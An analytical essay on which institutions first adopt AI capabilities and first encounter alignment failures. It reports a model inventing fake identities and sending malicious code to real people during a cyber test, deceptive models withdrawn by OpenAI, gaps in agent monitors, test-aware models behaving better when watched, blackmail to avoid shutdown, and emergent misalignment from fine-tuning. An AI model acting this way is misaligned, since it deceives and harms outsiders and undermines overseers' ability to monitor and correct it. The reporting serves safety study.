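Testers can improve their chances of seeing a model misbehave by inventing situations likely to provoke it. But Anthropic's automated tester was poor at imitating the very long working sessions in which the worst incidents happened. Small trials with outside partners found no serious incidents either, probably in part because those partners used the model much less than Anthropic did.

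A company's staff cannot find all of a model's failures by using it themselves. OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that some failures appear only across the full range of real-world use. Engineers ask for different things than the public does, which may be one reason OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT in 2025 that flattered its users.

### OpenAI withdraws two models

OpenAI has also found problems in a model that only its staff were using. In July 2026 it disclosed that it had taken an unreleased model out of internal use for further testing. An OpenAI employee known online as roon called it a "well loved system" and said removing it had slowed the company's work. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz welcomed the decision but warned that a company that keeps patching individual problems without fixing their cause is "sitting on a time bomb".

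Mowshowitz also quotes the journalist Alex Heath, who heard from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI had paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks and was holding back a larger training run.

On 28 September Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that the company had dropped the October release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. In this case OpenAI found the problem through testing before the public had the model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

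### The British test of Mythos 5

The fullest account of a frontier model misbehaving comes from AISI, the UK government's testing body. In July 2026, an agent running on Mythos 5 invented people to help get malicious code into a public software project. AISI was using seven models to compare two simulated networks, and each agent had to find a protected piece of data inside one. AISI intended the agents to use the internet to download tools, but did not specifically tell them to leave other people alone.

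Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the count for Mythos 5. AISI counted 19 separate actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions during one long effort between 25 and 28 July. Besides targeting the software project, it sent files and messages to real people to try to get them or their AI coding assistants to run its code. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

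The project's maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only inside an isolated environment. AISI stopped every run within an hour of noticing the unusual traffic and published its findings a week later. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. AISI has since searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

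### Replaying the incident

During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as "personas", meaning characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to believe this, it was mistaken about the facts and its intentions were less worrying. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation at AISI to find out what the model would do with better information (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

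An agent on a long task cannot fit its whole history in its context window, so software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let Mythos 5 continue. A simulator generated the responses from websites, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, the researchers gave the model the same summary and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

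With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would break the rules and harm a real person. But while working on the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section with the instruction "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

This is strong evidence that missing information was not the main problem, since the model could draw the right conclusion when asked. But its reasoning may not have addressed the question while it was working. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs included any explicit reasoning about real harm. The wording of the question also mattered. Six of the seven models often attacked after saying that it would hurt someone, but when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just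 three models' answers clearly contradicted their actions.

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that he was an AI agent because his project contained a file of instructions for Claude. A human programmer who used Claude would have the same file, so it was no evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

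They also placed eight models in 100 invented scenarios to see whether the incident had been a fluke.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

These figures do not measure how often the models would do this in ordinary work, because each scenario began after several failed attempts at a hacking challenge, when an outside target was especially tempting. GPT-6 Astra's result is particularly hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

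### Two explanations for the newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for completing tasks and so biases their reasoning towards carrying on. They also think that Anthropic's alignment training may work better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. They call their evidence about training indirect because they lacked detailed information about it.

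Anthropic first responded in August, when it told Axios that the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate agents safely (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). By October, when it published its own analysis alongside AISI's, it was much more critical of the model. It called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

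Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could come from better training, or the newer models could be better at recognising a test. The possibility of being in an alignment test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in runs of the newer Claude models.

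AISI concluded that it could not separate the two explanations, and that seems right. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested might still attack someone during real work. Better evidence would have to come from situations the newer models take to be real. Their developers are well placed to collect it from their own staff's daily use.

### How developers watch their agents

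Anthropic uses AI to read records of its agents' work and flag suspicious behaviour. This usually happens after the agent has acted, although other tools can block some actions immediately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced on 31 August that the company had extended this monitoring to most of its internal use of agents. Mowshowitz's summary of the August risk report lists an earlier case in which unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources.

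OpenAI described its own monitoring system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026). The company now monitors all evaluations and all reinforcement learning of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The nonprofit evaluator METR had tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents as it stood in July and found gaps.

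The replays of the British incident also suggest that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be misled if the model has already wrongly concluded that its targets are fictional. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a similar incident during one of the company's own tests.

### Do developers report only what suits them?

Most of what outsiders know about internal use comes from companies that have a reason to look both capable and careful, and that choose which incidents to describe and when. Anthropic removed some passages from its *Alignment Risk Update*, partly to protect commercial information. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post on an online forum, argues that the company published its assessment later than its own policy required, since partners seem to have had the model well before 7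 April. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has questioned whether Anthropic's tests were reliable enough to rule out a misaligned model.

Developers can reply that they have published much that embarrasses them. Anthropic acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and wrote that the same standard of work would be insufficient for more capable models. It showed the removed passages to its technical staff and promised to show them to some outside reviewers. OpenAI gave up a planned release. These examples are a fair answer to the charge that companies publish only good news, but readers cannot tell from them how much the companies have left out.

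A company may also leave out a failure because it has not found it. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner had set up the tests incorrectly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while collecting records to show METR, the company discovered that its search had missed some transcripts. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

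## What the cases show about who leads, and what secrecy may hide

Anthropic's staff were the first to use Mythos Preview, but the first users of older capabilities included an air force, city police, a magazine and a state government. The table compares the main cases, and its last column lists the first people known to have seen each system fail in real work. "Agencies" means security agencies.

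| Capability | Main research sponsor | First operational user | First large-volume user | Adoption lag | Who first saw failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | US armed forces, CIA, National Science Foundation | Air Force and nuclear research centres, 1963–64 | Air Force, 1964 | Agencies and civil users 0–1 years | Air Force editors |
| Fingerprint matching | FBI | City police, about 1977 | FBI, about 1979 | Agencies 0; civil users up to 12 years | Police examiners |
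| Recognising a few spoken words | Pentagon, telephone companies | State of Illinois, 1978 | NTT, 1980s | Civil users 0; armed forces over 10 years; NSA unknown | Telephone companies and callers |
| Searching recorded calls | Pentagon, intelligence agencies | NSA, 2004–06 | NSA | Agencies 0; civil users unknown | Intelligence analysts |
| Face recognition | Defense Department | Businesses, licence offices and a sheriff, 1997–98 | Probably US visa checks, 2004 | Agencies and civil users under 1 year | Staff who checked matches by eye |
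| Guiding missiles by map matching | US Air Force and Navy | Air Force, 1959 | Navy, 1991 | Agencies 0; few others needed it | Military analysts |
| Recognising everyday objects | Universities, companies | Google, 2013 | Google, 2013 | Civil users 0; armed forces over 4 years | Google's users |
| Chatbots | AI companies | OpenAI's staff, then the public, 2022 | The public, by January 2023 | Intelligence agencies up to 18 months | Users of Bing and ChatGPT |
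| Mythos-class models | Anthropic | Anthropic's staff, February 2026 | Anthropic's staff | Partners under 6 weeks; NSA under 8 weeks | Anthropic's staff |

Security agencies or defence departments paid for at least part of the research in six of these nine cases, but they were the first users by a clear margin in only three. This gap probably explains much of the common belief that they use new capabilities first. Someone who learns that the CIA funded translation research can easily assume that spies relied on the results long before anyone else did.

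### The verdict

To pass the test, security agencies must have been clearly first in more than half of the cases. The nine rows leave out several tasks within speech recognition and computer vision. The total rises to 17 if we add transcription, keyword spotting in short replies, speaker verification, finding a known voice, reading print, reading handwriting and positioning factory parts, and count radar guidance and camera guidance separately.

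Security agencies were clearly or probably first in five of the 17 tasks (29%): fingerprint matching, searching recorded calls, finding a known voice and the two kinds of missile guidance. Translation, transcription and face recognition were ties. If all three ties were counted for the agencies, their total would rise to eight (47%), just under half. The count also depends on how finely the tasks are divided. For example, treating the two kinds of missile guidance as one task would reduce the agencies' total by one.

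Companies, civil offices or the public were the first users in the other nine tasks, a bare majority. But in at least four of those nine, the first user was the developer: AT&T with keyword spotting, Hitachi with factory cameras, and OpenAI and Anthropic with language models. Civil users other than the developers were first in only about five tasks, no more than the security agencies were.

No single kind of institution has been the first to adopt new AI capabilities in every period. The hypothesis that developers lead fits the cases before the 1990s poorly, but it fits both language model cases well, since the companies' own staff were the first adopters. Two cases are not many, but there is also good reason to expect the pattern to continue, because AI companies do a lot of the work that their models are good at.

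### What made institutions move early

Most early adopters, including the FBI, the NSA and American banks, had more work than their staff could do, but a backlog does not determine who goes first. The Air Force adopted machine translation when, according to ALPAC, the government had plenty of translators. The Pentagon had far more drone video than it could watch, yet it started using object recognition more than four years after Google.

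It also helped if an institution could use rough results. An Air Force engineer could discard most foreign papers after reading a bad translation, and a casino guard could look through hundreds of possible matches. Banks could profit from software that read only half their cheques. The European Commission, which needed text it could publish, took more than ten years to bring SYSTRAN into general use.

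Exclusive data gave the FBI and the NSA an advantage over everyone else. Companies now have larger collections of ordinary speech, photographs and text, so the agencies' advantage is now mainly in unusual material such as intercepted calls and infrared video.

The government also used to have a financial advantage. The Air Force could afford a translation service that cost more than hiring outside translators. The government no longer has that advantage with large AI models, and the Pentagon struggles to get enough computing power.

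Procurement rules and closed networks slow security agencies down, and such delays matter more than they used to. In 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's public release, Microsoft announced a version for top-secret networks. By then, rival companies had released better models. A delay of that length would have mattered little in the 1970s, when Canada's weather service adopted machine translation 14 years after the first users.

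### Two theories of adoption

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), asks why some armed forces adopt new ways of fighting and others do not. The two main variables in his adoption-capacity theory are financial intensity and organisational capital. Financial intensity is how much the innovation costs, which depends partly on whether companies already make the equipment for civilian customers. Organisational capital is an institution's ability to change how it works. Horowitz judges it by how much the institution spends on experiments, how old it is and how narrowly it defines its main task. Age matters because an older organisation has had more time to accumulate rules, and more time for groups of staff to form who have a reason to resist change.

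Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and organisational change, so few navies have used them well. Suicide bombing costs very little but requires a group to reorganise itself, and Horowitz found that young terrorist groups adopted it more readily than old ones.

The theory fits Project Maven well. The Pentagon had the money, and companies had already developed the technology. A small team fielded a first version within months, but the department took years to give the project an established place in its budget. The theory also fits the FBI, which paid for automatic fingerprint matching and then fell behind younger systems in the states. ChatGPT was free and required no reorganisation, so the theory would predict that individuals could adopt it before any large institution. But Horowitz was explaining how innovations spread among armed forces and armed groups, and his theory does little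 to explain who has a reason to want a capability.

Eric von Hippel, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found in a 1976 study of scientific instruments that users rather than manufacturers had invented, built and first tried about 80% of the important innovations. In 1986 he described "lead users", who face a need months or years before most of the market does and would benefit greatly from meeting it. They often build a solution themselves because nobody is selling one yet.

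The FBI was a lead user of fingerprint matching, and AT&T of keyword spotting. AI developers fit the definition even better. They needed software that could write code and run experiments, stood to gain more from it than almost anyone, and knew how to build it. Von Hippel's theory fits missile guidance less well, because most of the market never came to share the Navy's need. It also fails to explain why the Pentagon waited for Google despite its large volume of drone video. Horowitz's theory does explain this, because the department needed the technology but found it hard to reorganise.

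### Trying other capabilities

Security agencies care about translation, fingerprints, speech, faces and images, so this choice of cases may make them seem to lead more often than they do. Four other capabilities make a useful comparison.

Credit scoring predicts from facts about a borrower whether he will repay. In its simplest form, the lender gives each fact x a number of points a and adds them up:

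score = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

Fair, Isaac built its first credit-scoring system for an American lender in 1958. US customs officers began scoring cargo and travellers for risk more than thirty years later, in the 1990s. Card-fraud detection followed a similar course. In 1992 HNC Software introduced Falcon, a neural network that compared each purchase with the cardholder's usual spending, and sold it to banks.

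Amazon began recommending products in 1998 by finding items that the same customers tended to buy. GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, let outside programmers try its coding assistant Copilot in June 2021, after its own employees had used it. There is no public record of a security agency using either kind of tool earlier.

Adding these four reduces the agencies' share from five in 17 to five in 21, or 24%. But the four additions are all useful to businesses, so including them biases the sample the other way. It is fairer to count only capabilities that almost any large institution could use. Translation, transcription, face recognition, reading print, object recognition, chatbots and coding assistants arguably qualify. Security agencies tied in the first three and came later in the other four, so they had no clear win. Including the ability to search recorded calls,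 which call centres might want, would give them one win in eight.

The public record therefore contradicts the common belief that security agencies lead, most clearly for general-purpose capabilities. These agencies do lead in tasks that hardly anyone else needs to do, such as finding one voice among millions of intercepted calls.

### Measuring secret leads with cryptography

A secret user could have started before any of these dates. Its hidden lead is how far ahead it was of the public record. Cryptography, the mathematics of codes, is the best field for measuring hidden leads because intelligence agencies and universities worked on the same problems, and some of the agencies' dates have since become public.

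In an ordinary cipher, the sender and the receiver must share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that requirement. In the best-known version, RSA, the receiver multiplies two prime numbers, p and q, and publishes the product n with another number, e. Anyone can turn a message m into a coded message c, and the receiver uses a secret number d to turn it back:

c = mᵉ mod n, m = cᵈ mod n

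"Mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Suppose p is 3 and q is 11, so n is 33, and suppose e is 3 and d is 7. The message 4 becomes 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33. Raising 31 to the seventh power and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. Working out d requires p and q. They are easy to find when n is 33, but no known method is practical when n is the product of two primes hundreds of digits long.

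James Ellis of GCHQ had the general idea of public-key cryptography in 1969, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found essentially the RSA method in 1973. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea in 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced RSA in 1977. GCHQ had a secret lead of about seven years on the idea and four on the method. It admitted this only in 1997, after others had been using the technique for years.

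The NSA considered the Diffie-Hellman technique classified even though Diffie and Hellman had worked without any secret material, according to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014). In July 1977 an NSA employee wrote to Hellman's publisher suggesting that such papers might break arms-export law. Hellman still presented his group's latest work at a conference that October, after Stanford's lawyer advised that doing so was legal.

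GCHQ discovered the method first, but there is no public evidence that it put the method into operation in those years, when computers were slow at handling such large numbers. The agencies also needed it less than businesses did, which made the businesses the lead users in von Hippel's terms. Bobby Inman, who became NSA director in 1977, visited universities to ask why researchers cared about cryptography and learned that they were trying to protect commercial computers, a problem the NSA had hardly considered.

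### IBM and differential cryptanalysis

A longer hidden lead concerned a way of attacking ciphers called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the results differ. Many ciphers mix a message a with a key k by an operation written ⊕, which compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they disagree. Mixing two messages, a and b, with the same key leaves their difference unchanged:

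(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The attacker can therefore follow the difference through this step without knowing the key. The cipher then replaces groups of bits using fixed tables. If a table turns a given difference into a particular result unusually often, the attacker can test which keys would produce the pattern he sees.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a technique for breaking ciphers, in 1990. Four years later Don Coppersmith of IBM disclosed that the company's designers had known about it since 1974, about 16 years before the academics published it. The designers had chosen the tables in the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that banks used widely, to resist the technique, and had kept quiet about it after discussions with the NSA.

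IBM found the technique without the NSA's help, so the case does not show that the agency was ahead of a company with a good reason to look, though it is often cited as proof of the NSA's superiority. According to Steven Levy's history *Crypto* (2001), the NSA apparently knew of the technique already. If so, both were ahead of the universities, and IBM had caught up with the agency.

The NSA most clearly influenced DES by bargaining for a shorter key. Stanford Magazine reports that the agency wanted IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so removing eight left an attacker with 1/256 as many to try.

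### A lead of "a handful of years"

In a mailing-list post, *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?*, the cryptographer Matt Blaze (2008) found the evidence on the NSA's ability inconsistent. The strength of DES and of Skipjack, a cipher the NSA designed, suggested that insiders had sophisticated methods decades ago. But the agency had also made blunders, including early problems with its SHA algorithm and weaknesses in Clipper, a chip meant to let the government decode encrypted calls.

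Blaze also described an internal NSA paper from 1989 about sharing codebreaking technology with other countries. It presented an imaginary debate in which both sides accepted that public expertise was growing fast. The side opposed to sharing argued mainly that the outside world was slow to put good theory into practice. Blaze suspected that the agency still had a large advantage in areas that interested civilians less, such as decoding unknown radio signals. That matches the pattern in speech recognition and missile guidance.

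At a conference in 2010, Brian Snow, a former technical director of the NSA, estimated that the agency was still ahead in cryptography, but only by "a handful of years", compared with a huge gap in the 1980s. According to Pickens in *NSA Still Ahead In Crypto, But Not By Much*, Snow explained that the agency could read what academics published while publishing nothing itself. Shamir, who was on the same panel, objected that none of the declassified titles from NSA technical journals up to 1983 mentioned public-key encryption. Snow replied that people who develop a technology separately may use different names for it.

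Snow knew far more than his critics about what the NSA could do, but he had spent his career there and could not show his evidence. Shamir's objection is weaker than it sounds, because GCHQ called its version of public-key cryptography "non-secret encryption", so a search for the usual name would miss it.

| Discovery | Known in secret | Published | Hidden lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | GCHQ, 1969 | 1976 | 7 years |
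| RSA method | GCHQ, 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974, and apparently the NSA | 1990 | 16 years |
| Cryptography in general (Snow's estimate) | NSA, 2010 | – | "a handful of years" |

### Would a hidden lead change the verdict?

A hidden lead changes who was first in a case if it is longer than the gap between the public user and the agency. The US armed forces were about four and a half years behind Google in object recognition, and intelligence analysts were at most 18 months behind the public in using chatbots. If security agencies had a hidden lead of five years in every kind of AI, they would have been first in both of those cases and in the three ties, and so in at least ten of the 17 tasks. The answer to who leads therefore depends on whether the figures from cryptography apply to AI.

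These cases probably exaggerate how well an agency could hide a lead in AI. Breaking codes is the NSA's central purpose, and it has employed large numbers of mathematicians for decades. An important mathematical result may need only a few people and some paper, so an agency can keep it secret. A frontier AI model needs enormous numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity, and engineers whom the large companies pay very well. Hiding all that for five years would be much harder.

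What is known of the agencies' AI also suggests that they have a short lead over companies or none. The NSA got its transcription program and its Mythos models from companies, and the CIA built its chatbot on companies' models. An agency could still have a small secret programme that outperforms companies at one narrow task, such as recognising a particular type of radar.

An agency could also gain a hidden lead by using a company's model in a new way, without building anything itself. This kind of lead is easier to keep secret because neither chips nor engineers have to move. But it could not begin until the company had the model, so for a new frontier model it would last months at most.

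### The weaknesses AI found in 2026

In 2026 AI companies privately told the NSA about advances in the agency's own speciality, months before the public heard of them. On 2 December the NSA told the owners of classified systems to switch immediately to post-quantum cryptography, codes that should withstand a future quantum computer. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the call followed disclosures by leading AI companies.

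Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed". They did not affect the new post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

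According to VandeHei, the talks with the government had begun in the summer, and Google was involved to a lesser extent. He wrote that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The news alarmed the NSA, and the administration asked the companies to pause the work.

Several experts tried to work out which codes were in danger. Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince* that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read the NSA's guidance as a sign that 256-bit elliptic curves might be broken. Elliptic-curve systems protect a secret number with a calculation on a curve's points that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. The best published general attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps on a 256-bit curve and 2¹⁹² on a 384-bit one. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that a widely used 256-bit curve was broken, although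 cryptographers use that word even when the only known attack is impractical.

### Did the NSA know already?

In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) argues that the NSA had known of a weakness in these curves for at least 11 years. In 2015 it removed the 256-bit curve from its list of approved methods and required 384 bits instead, but it restored RSA with keys only about as strong as the 256-bit curve. It also advised suppliers not to spend much on adopting elliptic curves if they had not already done so. The December 2026 guidance still allows the methods on the 2015 list as a stopgap. Wang doubts that an agency that had just learned of an attack could be sure the attack would not soon work on larger curves.

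This theory would explain several odd decisions, but each has another possible explanation. The NSA said in 2015 that it was preparing for quantum computers, and that it was keeping RSA because older equipment would remain in use longer than planned. The earlier list had allowed the 256-bit curve only for information up to Secret and required the 384-bit curve for Top Secret, so a single standard for both would naturally use the larger curve. Wang also assumes that the NSA heard of the discovery a few weeks before its announcement. If the talks began in the summer, the NSA had months to study how far the attack might extend.

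The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after a briefing from the NSA, he said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". He may have meant new to the public, and his centre is part of GCHQ, which would not willingly reveal an old secret. But he did not have to call the discovery new.

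The NSA's alarm fits either account, because an agency could be alarmed by an attack it had never seen or by learning that others could now use one it had relied on for years. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) concludes that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA knew. Outsiders could not calculate the length of a hidden lead even if the NSA published its dates, because the companies have withheld theirs.

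The episode is better evidence about AI than about codebreaking. Two companies had unreleased models strong enough to find flaws in mathematics that specialists had studied for decades, and the government learned of this because the companies told it. The companies now have a hidden lead of their own over everyone they have not told. IBM was in a similar position in 1974, when it knew of differential cryptanalysis and agreed to keep quiet. But as with GCHQ in the 1970s, making a discovery does not mean using it, and there is no public evidence that anyone has used these discoveries to read real traffic.

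The NSA may try to make sure it hears first next time. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Reuters report that the agency is considering rules that could require security clearances for AI research on cryptography and give the NSA a first look at the findings. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such work. In the late 1970s Inman arranged for researchers to submit papers voluntarily before publication, and the system lasted about a decade before the number of civilian uses overwhelmed it. A compulsory version would put the NSA ahead of other outsiders, but still behind the developers' own staff.

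## Where alignment failures are likely to appear first

AI developers' staff now use a frontier model before anyone else, but they may not be the first to see it fail, because an institution that starts later may use it far more, or in conditions where it is more likely to fail.

A simple model separates these effects. Let n be the number of consequential actions that AI takes for an institution each month, such as running code or sending a message, and let p be the chance that any one of them is an alignment failure. The institution's failure rate is

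λ = n × p

If failures are independent and everyone starts at the same time, the chance that institution i has the first failure is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates:

P(i is first) = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₖ)

A raffle works the same way, since someone who holds 20 of the 33 tickets has a 61% chance of winning. All the inputs in this example are invented:

| Institution | Actions per month | Failures per million actions | Failures per month | Chance of being first |
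|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 10 million | 2 | 20 | 61% |
| Security agency | 0.5 million | 6 | 3 | 9% |
| The public | 100 million | 0.1 | 10 | 30% |

Each of the agency's actions is three times as likely to fail as one of the developer's, but the agency takes so few actions that it will probably not have the first failure. The public has a 30% chance of having the first failure because it takes so many actions, even though they hardly ever fail.

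Starting early helps the developer find common failures much more than rare ones. At 20 failures a month, a developer has a 99% chance of seeing at least one during a week when nobody else has the model. If a more serious kind of failure were 1,000 times rarer at every institution, the developer would see one every 50 months on average, and a six-week head start would give it only about a 3% chance of seeing one before anyone else had the model. After that, the chances would be the same as in the table. Adoption order is therefore a poor predictor of who will have the first rare failure.

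Real values for these inputs are scarce. Anthropic found fewer than one clear cover-up per million coding transcripts, but that rate is for only one kind of failure at one company.

### Autonomy, safeguards and unfamiliar conditions

The number of consequential actions a model takes depends on how much freedom an institution gives it. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the Pentagon used Claude more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent. Claude appeared only in tightly controlled parts of a classified system and could not launch a weapon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* that frontier systems were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons.

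*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, predicts pressure to loosen such limits as models improve. A model that analyses intelligence well becomes more valuable if it can see more data, and one that hacks well is most effective with direct internet access. Wider permissions would increase the number of consequential actions and the harm that each could do.

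CNAS also gives several reasons why each action may be more likely to fail in national security work. War produces situations unlike those in training, and these may reveal that a model has learned the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the right. An enemy may also create confusing situations on purpose. Spies and soldiers sometimes have to conceal, deceive or use force, which developers usually train models to avoid. A military model would have to learn when someone has authorised such behaviour, without carrying it over into other work.

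These arguments are plausible, but CNAS acknowledges that there has been little research on whether military settings make models misbehave more. The agency's invented rate of 6 per million could be too high or too low.

Armed forces also have long experience of testing dangerous equipment. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot missile battery let an Iraqi missile through, and 28 American soldiers died. Accidents like this led to decades of investment in testing. But engineers can't check a neural network by following its rules, as they can with ordinary software, because it has no such list of rules.

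*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that talk of an AI arms race is also weakening safety standards. It notes that the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed explicit limits on the risk of death from nuclear power during an earlier arms race, while governments have yet to agree on equivalent limits for AI. The Department of War's stated willingness to accept "imperfect alignment" supports this concern.

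Agencies may also want models with fewer safeguards. The Department of War, for example, demanded that Anthropic lift its restrictions on Claude. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) calls for closed military models that never refuse a request.

Lifting a contractual restriction lets people use a model for more things but doesn't change the model. Training the model not to refuse does change it, and may remove a check that would have stopped it from carrying out a harmful plan of its own.

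### Failures that need a stronger model

The group that uses AI most is most likely to see a failure first when the failure is one that any model might have. Almost any chatbot can flatter its users, for example, so the public will often be the first to encounter a new form of flattery. But a model can copy itself to an outside computer only if it is skilled enough to get past the defences. Below that threshold, the chance of this failure is zero for each action, so even 100 million actions will not produce it.

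The first institution to hold a model above the threshold therefore carries all the risk until someone else gets it. If the developer in the example shares the model with the agency but not with the public, the developer's chance of having the first failure is 20 in 23, or 87%, and the agency's is 13%. A restricted release raises the agency's chance compared with a public one, but the developer is still more likely to fail first, even before counting the time when only it had the model.

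AI developers may face models that copy themselves before national security agencies do. CNAS suggests that the agencies may be first, because they are the most likely to use models with the best offensive hacking skills, but Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview weeks before the NSA is known to have had it. To copy itself, a model also needs access to the file that contains its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and that file is normally on computers that the developer owns or rents. An agency would face the same danger if it ran its own copy of the model.

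Agencies could well be the first to see failures that happen during a cyberattack. For example, an AI agent already inside a foreign network might break into a hospital's computers without being told to. Developers would rarely put a model in that position, but they are the most likely to see a model sabotage its successors, since they use models to build new ones.

### Shared models and suspected tests

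Failures at different institutions are not fully independent, because many institutions use the same model. Models from different companies can also have similar faults. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that models from across the industry sometimes took extreme actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic has since changed its safety training.

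Suppose a hidden fault makes every institution's actions 100 times as likely to fail. Each institution's chance of failing first stays the same because all the rates rise together, but the others will have failures soon after the first. If the fault appears only after a particular event, such as a piece of news, they may all have failures on the same day. CNAS recommends that agencies buy models from at least two independent developers, so that one fault does not affect every system and one model can help check another.

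Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. In some of Anthropic's 2025 alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more. Tests may therefore underestimate p. If they underestimate it by the same factor everywhere, the chances in the table would not change. But a model might mistake a real military operation for an exercise and take risks it would otherwise avoid, much as Mythos 5 treated a real software maintainer as a character in a simulation.

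### Training on insecure code

An agency that customises a model may change far more than it intends. The usual method is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on examples of a particular task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code made it misbehave on subjects unrelated to code.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe and extend the experiment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't warn the user about it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks.

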